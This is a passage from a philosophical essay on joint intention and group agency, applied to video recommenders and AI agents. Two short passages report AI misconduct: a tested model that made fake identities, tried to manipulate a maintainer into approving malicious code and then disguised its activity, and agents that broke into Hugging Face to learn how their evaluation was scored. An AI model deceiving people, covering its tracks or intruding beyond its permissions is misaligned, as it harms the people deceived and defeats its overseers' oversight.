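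Warneken and colleagues suggest that the children were perhaps trying to restore a shared goal. But a child who wants the block to bounce again has reason to get the man moving even if she thinks of him as just part of the trampoline. A better test compares children who have agreed to play together with children who have not. *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* reports such a test, in which a puppet stopped on its way to fetch some containers. Of the children who had agreed to play with the puppet, 67 per cent waited for it or helped it, compared with 20 per cent of those who had played individually. The agreement made a difference, as Gilbert would expect. But these children were three, and in a related study two-year-olds distinguished less clearly between playing together and playing side by side. It is doubtful whether an 18-month-old who waves at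 a motionless adult has any idea of a commitment.

The result for chimpanzees rests on only three animals, all young. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 18 adult bonobos and chimpanzees and five infant bonobos. When the experimenter dropped the hose, more than 60 per cent of the adults signalled to the experimenter on the first trial. None of the infants did. Age may therefore explain the earlier finding better than species does. But every trial interrupted a joint game, so the adults' signals could also mean only that they wanted the game to continue. Other evidence favours Tomasello. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes pairs of chimpanzees that could get bananas only if both gave up their raisins. With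 a barrier between them, the chimpanzees never called or gestured to each other before they set off, whereas children in the same situation often communicated.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to identify joint intention in software from its behaviour. Many apps send a notification to a user who has not opened them for a few days. By the measure of the 2006 experiment, such an app tries to bring back a partner who has stopped. But nobody would conclude that it shares a goal with the user, because it sends the message on a schedule or when a model predicts a response, whether or not the user ever agreed to anything. The puppet study at least suggests looking for behaviour that depends on whether there has been an agreement.

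### Engineers, viewers and AI agents

The four accounts can be applied to three pairings: engineers with one another, a viewer with her feed, and a user with a conversational AI agent (a language model connected to tools such as a web browser).

| Account | Engineers who build a feed | A viewer and her feed | A user and an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Met if each sees her work as part of what "we" are doing | Fails: the software has no we-intention | The user may have a we-intention; the agent has none on Searle's view of programs |
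| Gilbert | Met where they have openly agreed | Fails: neither has expressed readiness to the other | The words of agreement are there, but nothing is owed |
| Bratman | Met in a small team of equals | Fails: no interlocking intentions and no meshing plans | Mesh and responsiveness look possible; mutual dependence fails |
| Tuomela | Met only if they act for the group's reason | Fails: no group, so no group reason | Fails unless the agent can act for a group's reason |

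Suppose five engineers agree at a meeting to release a new ranking formula by March. One delays a change to the logs because a colleague needs the old format for another week. If any of the five quietly stops work, the others have grounds for complaint. This is an ordinary joint intention, and it can count as one under all four accounts.

It is less clear how far the intention extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student whose rocket research is funded by a government that wants to win the space race. He cares about his career and mortgage, and not at all about the race. Similarly, an engineer may know that her company wants longer viewing sessions and care only about her salary. If she intends that the team release the formula, Bratman's account still includes her, because it lets people take part for different reasons. Tuomela's we-mode would leave her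 out. Her having a manager is another problem for Bratman's account, because he restricts it to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. He sets aside school trips led by a teacher and orchestras with a conductor.

The five engineers' joint intention is also quite narrow. They intend to release a formula by March, and perhaps to raise average viewing time slightly. They do not jointly intend that a particular woman watch bread videos for two hours, and that outcome may be as unplanned as a traffic jam. If Christian List and Philip Pettit are right that some organisations are agents in their own right, the company could still have a goal that no engineer holds, but that goal would not come from the engineers' joint intention.

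The woman and her feed are more like the friends and the stranger on Fifth Avenue. They adjust to each other continually, but if she plans to be asleep by eleven, the ranking doesn't have to take account of that. In Searle's example of two cooks making hollandaise sauce, one pours while the other stirs. If each is merely taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing, they are not making the sauce together, even though it gets made. In the same way, the company takes advantage of the woman's habits while she takes advantage of its free videos.

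When she installed the app, she tapped "I agree" and entered a contract with a company about data and payment, but she made no commitment with the feed to watch anything. She can close the app in the middle of a video without owing the feed an explanation. If she is angry about what it showed her, she can complain to the company about its product.

An AI agent is a harder case. Suppose a user asks one to help her arrange a trip to Boston, and it replies, "Sure, let's plan it together," and writes a list of steps. When she mentions a dinner on Friday at seven, it drops a flight that lands at nine. When she decides to take the train instead, it looks for a hotel near the station. A plan that guides later steps and rules out incompatible ones is most of what Bratman means by an intention. Someone who follows Dennett could say that the agent intends to get her to Boston in time for dinner, if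 that description predicts what it does across enough situations.

Even so, the agent fits Bratman's structure only weakly. On Bratman's account, intentions resist reconsideration, but this agent gives up the whole trip as soon as she types that she has changed her mind. She would go on planning without it, on a travel website or with a pencil, so her intention does not depend on the agent's in the way that one friend's depends on the other's. It is also hard to say that the agent's intention is out in the open, because the list of steps she can read does not show whether the software would help if something unexpected happened or merely carry out the next item.

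On Searle's view, the agent has no we-intention, because running a program is not enough to have a mind. The user may still have one, like the man with the stalled car. "We're planning a trip" could then be a sincere report of her own state of mind, even though nobody is planning it with her.

Gilbert's account creates a different obstacle because it requires the parties to a joint commitment to owe something to each other. It does not require each party to have a personal intention to reach the end, so the objection that a machine has no intentions of its own is not decisive. The agent can also produce the words that usually make a joint commitment, which the encyclopedia entry on Tomasello's theory gives as "Want to X?" and "Sure". But on Gilbert's view the words matter because they create obligations on both sides. If the agent stops halfway, the user may type an angry message and receive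 an apology, but she wrongs nobody if she closes the window herself. Many philosophers think Gilbert is too strict when she says that neither party may withdraw alone. A weaker rule would let the user leave after giving notice, but it is hard to see why she would owe the agent even that.

### Partners of unequal ability

Strict conditions also seem to exclude partners whom most people would accept. A one-year-old who rolls a ball back and forth with her father has no set of plans about his plans. Warneken and colleagues note that most such games seem to depend on an adult to keep them going, and that until children are about 18 months old, a new toy or another child as partner disrupts the games almost completely. Bratman can reply that the complicated parts of an intention may be tacit dispositions, such as a tendency to be annoyed at having let the other person down. Or he can say that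 his conditions are only sufficient.

In *Quasi-Sociality* (2024), Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel use such unequal partnerships as a model for some dealings with artificial systems, which they argue fall between mere tool use and full cooperation between people. In an asymmetric joint action, the adult partner meets demanding conditions and the junior partner meets weaker ones. A father supplies most of what makes the ball game a game, and a user might do the same for a chatbot. The comparison explains why people form social habits with these systems so easily. It is less convincing as an argument that the software is a partner, because the child wants to play, cries when the game stops, and in a few years will be able to hold her father to a promise. She can take the junior role because of wants and abilities that she already has or is acquiring, and a chatbot's part in a conversation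 does not show that it has any of them.

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), by Sven Nyholm, avoids the comparison with children and argues that a self-driving car exercises a limited kind of agency, because it pursues goals on the road while following rules. People choose the destination, supervise the car and can stop it. Nyholm called this collaborative agency, with the human as manager. It is closer to the relation between a user and an AI agent than a walk down Fifth Avenue is. People can work together under someone's authority, as musicians do in an orchestra, but a violinist can also refuse to play. The car hands over control at a touch of the brake, so it has a goal in the thin sense, and the arrangement works equally well if only the passenger has an intention.

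The obvious objection is that all this describes tool use. A carpenter adjusts to his saw, relies on it and could not do the job without it, but the two have no joint intention to build a table. Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, comes close to conceding the point. He argues that people who write with GPT-2, an early text generator, form a single group with it that is responsible for the text. His criteria, taken from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, require every agent with a role in the group to have committed to abide by its decisions, and to know that the others have too. GPT-2 had made no such commitment and knew of none. It also wrote a mock news report in which unicorns had four horns, and only a human reader could see the mistake. Ferreira says that readers who doubt that algorithms contribute as people do can count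 them among the group's material resources. The group would still exist, but people would be its only agents and the algorithm would be their tool.

Present-day agents do much more than GPT-2 did, and recent work asks what kind of agent they might be. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Any collective that is not made up of human beings counts as non-human, so a woman and her AI agent would fall into the same category as a corporation, with no separate category for mixed pairs. Fourie also cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who conclude that current language models are not agents, because an agent must maintain itself and have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence. By that standard, a joint intention with a language model is impossible. The standard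 is far stricter than Bratman's, which concerns what a system does with its plans rather than how it maintains itself.

A system can be more than a tool without being anyone's partner, as the incident that Fourie opens with shows. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model, on cybersecurity tasks. In pursuit of its assigned goal, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Unlike a saw, the model organised its behaviour around another person's decisions, as a cooperative partner must. But in Bratman's terms it resembles the man who tricks his friend into taking the train, because its plan worked against what the maintainer intended and depended on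 his not knowing about it.

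## How an organised group can have goals that no member holds

Five engineers who release a ranking formula together may intend only to release it and raise viewing time slightly. Their company could still have a larger goal, if companies can have goals. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that many organised groups are agents in their own right, and that such a group can hold views and pursue goals that its members reject.

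*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) builds on the book and gives three conditions for an agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, given how it takes things to be. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. A company may meet them too. Its accounts and forecasts represent how things are, its targets and budgets represent its goals, and its employees act on both.

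These are conditions for having beliefs and goals. An intention also requires a commitment, and many companies seem to make commitments. For example, a firm that has budgeted for a March launch turns away projects that would need the same engineers that month.

List does not count every group as an agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not one. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good are not group agents either, even if they share an intention, because the individuals are still the agents. Joint intentions of the kind Bratman and Gilbert describe can help to build a group agent, but they are not enough. But the members of a group agent need not agree. A company's directors may fight over its direction for years while its competitors continue to predict correctly what it will do.

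### The discursive dilemma

A group's view can't always be the view of most of its members, as a small example shows. Suppose a video platform has a panel of three moderators. Its rule is to remove a post if the post makes a factual claim and the claim is false, and otherwise to leave it up. The panel considers a post about a brand of flour that supposedly contains chalk. Moderator A thinks that the post makes a factual claim and that the claim is false. B thinks it makes a factual claim that is true. C thinks the post is a joke, not a factual claim, but agrees with A that there is no chalk in the flour.

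| | Does it make a factual claim? | Is what it says false? | Should it come down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each moderator's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. By majority, the panel holds that the post makes a factual claim, that the claim is false, and that the post should stay up, which contradicts the panel's rule.

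The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found the same pattern, which legal theorists call the doctrinal paradox, in courts. Most of the judges may agree that a contract was valid, and most may agree that the defendant broke it, yet most may still find for the defendant. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalised the pattern, called it the "discursive dilemma", and argued that it will arise for any group that declares purposes. One inconsistent verdict may do the panel little harm, but someone whose similar post came down will later ask why the flour post stayed up, and the panel will need reasons that it can also apply to future cases. Pettit concluded that groups with purposes have to apply the discipline of reason to the group as a whole, and not only to each member.

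The panel can do this by voting only on the two premises and applying its rule to the results. It then removes the flour post, although two of the three moderators think it should stay. If the panel votes only on removal, the post stays up, but most members don't share a reason for keeping it. B would keep it because B thinks it is true, and C because C thinks it is a joke, but the other two members outvote each of them on that point.

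With one more premise, the panel can reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a post must also be harmful before the panel removes it. A rejects only this third premise, B rejects only the second, and C rejects only the first. Each premise gets two votes out of three, so the panel removes the post even though all three moderators believe it should have stayed up.

A board of directors could adopt a goal in the same way. Suppose three directors agree to aim for longer viewing sessions if the company needs more revenue, longer sessions would bring it in, and viewers would not resent them. Each director doubts a different condition, so each would have rejected the goal if deciding alone. The board still adopts it, and the company then hires engineers, sets bonuses and tunes its feed to lengthen sessions.

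The directors do have the goal in mind, however, since they adopted it, and each may sincerely intend to help the company achieve it, as a civil servant may carry out a policy that she voted against. But no director judges the goal to be a good one. On Hutchins's account of the Palau, by contrast, nobody had the new division of labour in mind beforehand.

### The impossibility result

The trouble extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining judgements on linked questions like the panel's can meet four reasonable-looking requirements at once. The procedure must work for any consistent views the members hold, and it must give the group complete and consistent views. It must give all members equal weight. The group's view on each question must depend only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

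The original case of the flour post shows why this fails for three members. Two moderators accept that the post makes a factual claim, two accept that it is false, and two accept that it should stay up. If every member has equal weight and every question is treated the same way, the panel must accept all three statements or reject all three. It can't accept them all, because its rule requires false factual claims to come down. Rejecting them all also breaks the rule, because the panel would be taking down a post that it holds to be true and to make no factual claim.

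A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one member decide everything, which gives up equality. It can decline to reach a view on some questions, but a panel reviewing a post has to either remove it or leave it up. The remedy that matters most for List and Pettit's theory is to drop the requirement that the group's view on a question depends only on members' views on that question. When the panel votes on premises, its view on removal still depends entirely on its members' views, but on their views about several questions taken together, which is why List calls the dependence "holistic".

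The result shows that a rational group's views can't always match its members' views question by question, but not that the group is a further subject which holds those views. Statisticians may report that the average family has 1.7 children, although no family does, and nobody thinks the average family is an extra family. Unlike an average, the panel acts on its judgement. It removes the post, cites the decision as a precedent, and may revise it if someone produces a bag of flour with chalk in it. If a group never acted on its collective judgements, the case for calling it an agent would be very weak.

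Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could form. For Pettit, a set of people becomes a group agent when it "gets its act together" by undertaking to reason collectively. But it seems that only an agent can undertake something, so the group would have to be an agent before it became one. One possible solution is for individuals to set up the group. Three moderators can jointly intend to create a panel with a voting rule, or a manager can design the rule and appoint them, and neither requires the panel to exist beforehand.

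### Whether group agents are useful fictions

List argues that we have reason to think companies really have goals, whereas many people will say that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is only shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The reason is provisional because a better theory might do without the property.

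Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of the view that group agents are fictions. The first treats talk of a group's agency as metaphor. The second holds that the agency really belongs to one or more individuals, for whom the group serves as a front. The third holds that a theory of the social world can do without group agents.

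The discursive dilemma answers the first two. "The panel thinks the post should come down" can't be shorthand for what the moderators think if all three think it should stay up. Nor is the panel a front for any one of them, since none of them got the outcome he wanted. A shell company that does whatever its only owner says is a front, so it makes sense to look for the intention in the owner. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit concludes more generally that people who want to build a group with the rationality any agent needs must give it an identity and integrity of its own.

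The third version is harder to answer. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, criticises List and Pettit's realism, and in another paper he disputes that ascribing agency to groups helps us to predict and explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit overlook how members interact strategically. In the original moderator case, for example, B wants the flour post to stay up and knows that the panel will vote only on the premises. She believes that the post makes a factual claim, but she can vote that it doesn't. C votes the same way, the premise fails, and the post stays up. An observer who treated the panel as a reasoner would say it had concluded that the post was a joke. In fact only C believed that, and B voted as she did only to keep the post up.

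If such voting is common, the group's apparent reasons are poor guides to its next decision, and we have to look to the members to explain what it does. This is a serious problem for the claim that group agency is indispensable, though it is less serious for some groups than for others. A moderator with four hundred posts to judge in a morning has little time for strategy, whereas directors who have known one another for ten years may vote strategically most of the time. List's argument applied only to groups that we can't explain without treating them as agents, and whether a particular company is one of them is partly an empirical question. Treating a group as an agent can also be useful without being indispensable. A sales representative may predict a customer's orders well by asking what the firm wants, even if someone who knew everyone in its purchasing department could do better.

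### Groups as artificial intelligence

List uses the theory to draw a parallel between companies and AI systems, both of which are non-human entities that may have beliefs and goals and act on them. He even suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. The logician Rohit Parikh had already used the phrase "social software" for voting systems and other procedures that use people to carry out a computation. The moderation panel fits this description literally, since its rule is a small program and the moderators supply the inputs.

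List also points out that a company and an AI system both combine information from many sources, have to keep their views consistent, and must revise them as things change. He compares Dennett's intentional stance, as a test for agency, with Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which an observer tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. List expects whatever passes one test to do well on a suitable version of the other. Unlike Dennett, he holds that meeting the three conditions makes a thing an agent, and he takes success in prediction only as evidence of agency.

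The two cases also differ in an important way, because employees make up a company while engineers only cause an AI system to exist. What the company thinks and does depends on what its employees think and do, but an AI system may depend little on its engineers once it is running. List compares the engineers to parents, who help to form their child but are not part of the adult he becomes. A company's goal is therefore made up of its members' attitudes, even when none of them shares it. If a recommender has a goal of its own, its engineers' attitudes helped to produce that goal but are not part of it. List uses the parallel mainly to argue about who should answer for harm, but it also bears on whether the two kinds of agent can combine.

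### A formal test for collective agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, put Dennett's idea in mathematical form and apply it to groups of people and software alike. Their test compares two models of a group. In the detailed model, each member makes decisions and has something to gain or lose. The simpler model replaces several members with one rational agent that has one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions, such as a change in what its members want or in what their actions cause.

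Interventions matter because many goals can fit what a group has done. A company that showed long videos last year may have wanted longer sessions, or it may have had a large stock of long videos. If its stock changes and it finds another way to lengthen sessions, that is evidence that it wanted longer sessions.

Jørgensen and colleagues mostly call a member rational if it makes the best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given what everyone else is doing. By this test alone, everything would count as an agent, because something that gains nothing from any outcome can't choose wrongly. They therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They also prove that members that behave the same way whatever happens around them can't form a non-trivial collective agent, provided the simpler model does not merge different situations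 to which the members respond.

The main example is an "actor-critic" system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. One part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor is scored on the critic's prediction, while the critic is scored only on how accurate its predictions are. Neither part is scored on how much reward the system actually receives.

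Suppose a small feed of this kind can show a woman either a bread video or a whale video, and the reward is 1 if she opens another video afterwards and 0 if she doesn't. She finishes the bread video with probability 0.8 and the whale video with probability 0.3. If she finishes a video she opens another with probability 0.9, and if she gives up on it she does so with probability 0.1. An accurate critic then predicts

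bread: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
whales: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

and the actor shows bread. Now suppose that her habits change. When she finishes a video she feels satisfied and usually puts her phone down, and when she gives up on one she usually looks for something better, so the 0.9 and the 0.1 change places. Once the critic has learned this, it predicts 0.26 for bread and 0.66 for whales, and the actor shows whales.

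A model with a single agent that chooses whichever video brings the higher expected reward makes the right prediction both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of the probabilities in their one-step version, so on their test the actor and the critic together form an agent whose goal is the reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested the single-agent description in 2023 without arguing for it. It explains how the pair can reliably choose whichever video leaves the woman more likely to open another, even though neither part, analysed alone, has any incentive to influence whether she finishes a video. The actor gains only from the critic's number, and the critic gains only from being right. An engineer who inspected the two components separately could wrongly conclude that nothing in the system works towards keeping her in the app.

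A shared goal is not enough for a group to count as a single agent under this test. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose between two options. Both receive 1 if they both choose the first option, 2 if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Once both have settled on the first option, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the second option for both, so a model of such an agent does not fit the pair, even though they want the same thing. But if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, the pair does count as one agent. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how we assume its members reason.

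### Countries that vote on pollution

Few real groups will match a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups matched one. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from her own country's pollution, up to a point, and loses from the world total. The researchers then changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would emit once everyone had adjusted to everyone else.

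The simpler model replaced the citizens with five agents, one for each country, whose preferences had the same mathematical form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate a change in the citizens' preferences into a change in their country's. The researchers then tested it on 500 new cases and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution levels.

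The country-level model cut the average error by 95.0 per cent under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, in which citizens report their preferences, payments between them remove any reason to lie, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. It cut the error by 88.6 per cent under median voting, where half the voters want more than the chosen level and half want less. The model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline under the third rule, which let a citizen drawn at random decide for the whole country.

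The first figure is less impressive than it looks. When a country maximises the sum of its citizens' benefits, and every citizen's benefit has the same mathematical form, the sum has that form too. As the researchers point out, they knew in advance that a country-level model would fit this rule exactly, so the remaining error measures only how well the network learned the translation. Median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one large citizen under that rule.

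The random dictator fails because no single set of preferences predicts the results from one draw to the next. After each draw, the country follows one citizen's preferences and so behaves just like an agent, but a different citizen may decide next time. A company that got a new chief executive with new priorities every month might be hard to predict in the same way, even if each of them was sensible.

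The simulation does not answer Moen's objection, because it leaves out the kind of voting he has in mind. The payments in the first scheme make honesty the best strategy, and for the second, the researchers computed the median of what citizens wanted. They call the simulation a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. To estimate the countries' preferences, they also had to assume that a change in how much pollution citizens want leaves part of those preferences unchanged, which they know to be true only under the first scheme.

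They also admit broader limits. They do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency, and their test does not depend on whether members think about one another the way partners in a joint intention do. They have no general theory of when collective agents will emerge. Their models describe a group whose members have finished adjusting to one another, so the models do not naturally cover systems that are still learning. For example, a recommender that keeps retraining while its viewers' habits change may never finish adjusting.

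### Groups of AI agents

Jørgensen and colleagues developed the test because they worry that simple AI systems might combine, without anyone planning it, into an agent with goals that none of them has separately. They suggest applying it to groups of agents built on language models, but leave that to others. A recent incident illustrates what such a study would have to establish. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded after a brief independent investigation in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how their evaluation was scored. Each agent could have had that motive on its own, so the finding does not show that the group had a goal of its own. To show that it did, investigators would need to know how the agents would have behaved together in other circumstances,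 for instance if half of them had received a different task. They would then have to compare the predictions of a model that treated the group as a single agent with those of a model that treated the agents separately.

### The company and its recommender

The same approach can help decide whether a company and its video recommender are one agent, two agents, or an agent with a tool. Suppose the board decides in January that it wants more paying subscribers and no longer cares about long sessions. The feed keeps favouring long sessions until the engineers change its formula in March, then ranks videos by how likely they are to lead to a subscription. On this evidence the recommender looks like a tool. Anyone who knows the formula can predict the rankings from what the engineers built the system to do, without treating it as having aims of its own.

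Over a year, an outsider who knew nothing about the board or the formula might make better predictions by treating the company, including its feed, as a single agent. If she supposed that this agent now wants subscribers, she could correctly expect changes in the company's prices and hiring as well as in its rankings.

Only a different response would suggest two agents. Imagine that the company wants people to sleep more, so the engineers lower the score of any video that keeps people watching after midnight. The retrained recommender then shows such gripping videos at half past eleven that people go on to watch for hours in another app. We could not predict this result from the company's aim, but we could predict it by supposing that the recommender serves to increase viewing before midnight. But that supposition only restates what the new formula rewards. To call the recommender a second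 agent, we would need evidence that it reaches the same outcome by new means when the old ones stop working. Researchers look for the same kind of evidence when they test a single system for goals.

All three descriptions could be accurate for the same firm, depending on the period and the change in question. This is not a problem for those who regard agency as a matter of prediction. For List, it leaves open whether the recommender is an agent, because he thinks that depends on what states it has. He allows that weaker AI systems may be best understood as advanced tools, and he is mainly concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own in uncontrolled surroundings. A feed falls between the two, because it does one narrow job, like a robotic floor cleaner, but does it among millions of people whose reactions no one can fully predict.

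Pettit's *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* suggests another way to separate the company from its feed. He argues that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, and that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. The company, unlike the feed, can promise an advertiser a million views and be held to it. This supports treating the company as the agent and the recommender as something it uses. However, Pettit proposes this standard for groups and accepts that other evidence may count for individual people, so a recommender's inability to make promises does not settle whether it is an agent.

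A tool can also become part of how a group thinks. Suppose the directors approve next year's budget based on the recommender's forecast that viewing will rise by four per cent. None of them has an opinion about viewing or could explain how the software arrived at the figure. The company still plans as if the forecast were true, so by List's conditions it may believe something that no member believes, for a reason unrelated to voting. List expects technology to blur the line between social and electronic hardware, and this would be an ordinary example.

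A goal could enter the company the same way. An engineer may have given finished videos extra weight in the formula six years ago and left without recording why. Every ranking since has favoured videos that people finish, though no director ever discussed it. Whether this is the company's goal depends on what the company does when somebody notices. If the board defends the weight and hires people to improve on it, the goal has become part of the company's plans. If the board is surprised and removes it, the company was only running software that served a goal it had never adopted.

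## How an algorithm can carry the intentions of a community

The engineer who gave finished videos extra weight assumed, like most people around him, that people finish what they like. Cooks look for empty plates, and theatre managers notice how many people leave at the interval. The formula has applied this shared habit of judgement ever since. Toscano thinks that every algorithm carries something of this kind. He locates the intentionality behind a feed in the shared practices of a community, which the code, the engineers and the company all draw on.

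### The argument in five steps

The argument combines philosophy, psychology and anthropology, and it can be set out as follows:

1. People think with symbols and tools that they learn from others, so a mind is a relation between a living thing and its situation, not something inside a head.
2. Intentionality is the mark of the mental, so it too belongs to these relations and not to a private inner world.
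3. Only a community can have original intentionality, because a state is about something only where social practices determine what counts as getting it right.
4. Intentionalities are therefore paths of action that a culture makes available to its members.
5. An algorithm is a script that people run again and again, and it puts these paths to work through tools and procedures.

Step 1 comes from Vygotsky, whose work also led to activity theory, and from his American contemporary George Herbert Mead. Vygotsky held that tools and signs are two forms of the same thing, though a tool mainly changes the world outside us and a sign mainly changes our own behavior, as when someone ties a knot in a handkerchief to remember an errand. Mead held that a child acquires a self by taking part in an existing group. He described mentality as an organism's relation to its situation, "mediated by sets of symbols".

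This is good evidence that people need others to learn to think, but much weaker evidence that thoughts are outside the head. A woman may have learned everything she knows about cooking from her grandmother, including the words she uses to plan a dinner, and her plan may still be a state of her brain. Mead's definition of mentality excludes that possibility but is not a reason to reject it.

Step 3 comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who wrote in 1994 that "only communities, not individuals, can be interpreted as having an original intentionality". A belief has to be able to be wrong, and Brandom thinks that people create the standard for being right or wrong by holding one another to it. If a child calls a fox a dog, the adults correct her, and their habit of correcting such mistakes is part of what makes the word "dog" mean dogs.

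Many philosophers deny that a state can be about something only if a community can correct it. A jay that hides acorns and comes back for them weeks later seems to have a state about the acorns, and it can be wrong about where they are, although no other jay corrects it. For Dennett and Millikan, natural selection sets the standard for error in such cases. Critics also object that people can't correct a claim unless they already have thoughts about what it means. Brandom answers that the first norms were only habits of approving and punishing what others did, which needed no prior thoughts. Even if he is right, a person, unlike the numbers in a recommender, helps to maintain the practices that give her thoughts their content, because she can correct others and accept correction from them.

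To explain step 4, Toscano imagines someone who is hungry and has nothing to eat at home. She can go to a supermarket, a restaurant or a place that gives out free food. In another period she could have gone hunting. Each culture offers a limited set of recognisable ways to deal with hunger, and she picks one and adapts it. He compares such an option to a path in the woods that forms because many people walk the same way, though none of them intended to make a path.

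Toscano calls the script in step 5 "recursive", meaning that people keep repeating it to get some task done and that its results affect later uses. In a companion paper, *Intentionalities of the Algorithm*, Toscano (2022) explains why he calls an algorithm a script and not a plan. His example is a 1961 piece by the artist George Brecht, which lists three things that can happen when a telephone rings: it rings until it stops, someone lifts the receiver and puts it back, or someone answers. A script like this connects actions with a typical situation and leaves open why anyone performs them, whereas a plan connects actions with an intention. On Bratman's account an intention is part of a plan, so if algorithms are scripts, they don't carry intentions in Bratman's sense, though Toscano does not draw this conclusion.

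Toscano uses the same argument to answer Finn, who wrote that algorithms want to know us completely. He replies that algorithms can't want anything by themselves, "but neither do we". In his view, wanting is a habit that children learn, and a vague need becomes a definite want only through the practices around us. A hungry person can want a takeaway only where there are takeaways. He concludes that "we want through" algorithms. Engineers design software to extract information about people only in a culture where extracting information is already an established practice. This last point is a fair correction to Finn, but "neither do we" goes too far, because people who learn what to want still do the wanting themselves, just as people who learn French speak it themselves.

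### Knotted cords and an unreadable book

If an intentionality is neither a physical object nor a private state, an observer needs some way to identify it. Toscano lists four ways, which he thinks can supplement one another. The first is Dennett's intentional stance, though Toscano objects that it treats every act as a means to some goal. Brandom and the philosopher Mason Cash look instead to social norms. A man who raises his hand at an auction is bidding because the gesture counts as a bid there. This approach requires the observer to know the norms, and it leaves little room for people who depart from them. Shaun Gallagher and Katsunori Miyahara start from interaction. On their view, we understand what a waiter with a notepad is doing because we know how we could respond to him. The fourth way is to look at a person's role in the wider system, much as a biologist looks at an animal's niche.

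Toscano recommends the last approach especially for studying vanished practices, and he gives two examples. The first is the khipus, sets of knotted cotton strings on which officials of the Inka Empire recorded tax assignments and census counts. After the Spanish conquest, people went on using khipus alongside European bookkeeping. Relying on a 2018 study by Manuel Medrano and Gary Urton, Toscano explains this by the social relations that the cords recorded and that Spanish accounts left out. The keepers eventually changed to other methods, and since nobody had written down the code, the ability to read khipus was lost. Researchers later found a colonial census that matched the knots, and they used it, together with what Inka witnesses had said about their economy and religion, to begin interpreting the khipus. Many khipus remain unread, and a match with one census does not show how to read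 them all, so Toscano's claim that scholars have now deciphered the khipus is too strong.

His other example is the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book at Yale, written in an unknown script by an unknown author. Nobody has connected it with a particular culture or purpose, and Toscano thinks this is why readers have failed to interpret it. He thinks we learn more from their attempts about their own assumptions than about the book.

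Toscano uses the khipus to argue that an old script becomes legible again once we recover the practice it served, and the Voynich manuscript to argue that we don't know where to begin without such a practice. But researchers had a matching document for the khipus and have none for the manuscript. A bilingual page might make the Voynich text readable even to someone who knew nothing about its makers' customs. The manuscript may also have no meaning to find. The cases do support the weaker claim that we may not be able to learn from an object alone what people used it for. If archaeologists dug up a recommender's weights in five hundred years, without the app, the logs or any account of advertising, they would have trouble discovering that the numbers concerned videos. But what people need to find an intentionality may differ from what makes it exist, and Toscano's cases bear mainly on finding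 it.

### Prayer, law and calculation

In the companion paper, Toscano looks for algorithms in practices much older than computers. He treats prayer as an algorithm because it is a set procedure for bringing the world into order. When worshippers join their palms and say "thy will be done" in the Lord's Prayer, he writes, they expect this to bring heaven and earth into agreement. Law is more like software. The Babylonian king Hammurabi had 282 laws written in the form "if this, then that" and displayed publicly on a stone. The laws ordered his territory, but they also tied his power to the god Marduk and marked everyone they covered as his subject.

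Calculation gives the clearest case of one procedure with different purposes. The *Sepher Yetzirah*, an early text of Jewish mysticism, gives the number of ways to arrange a set of letters. Two letters have two arrangements, three have six, and seven have

7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040.

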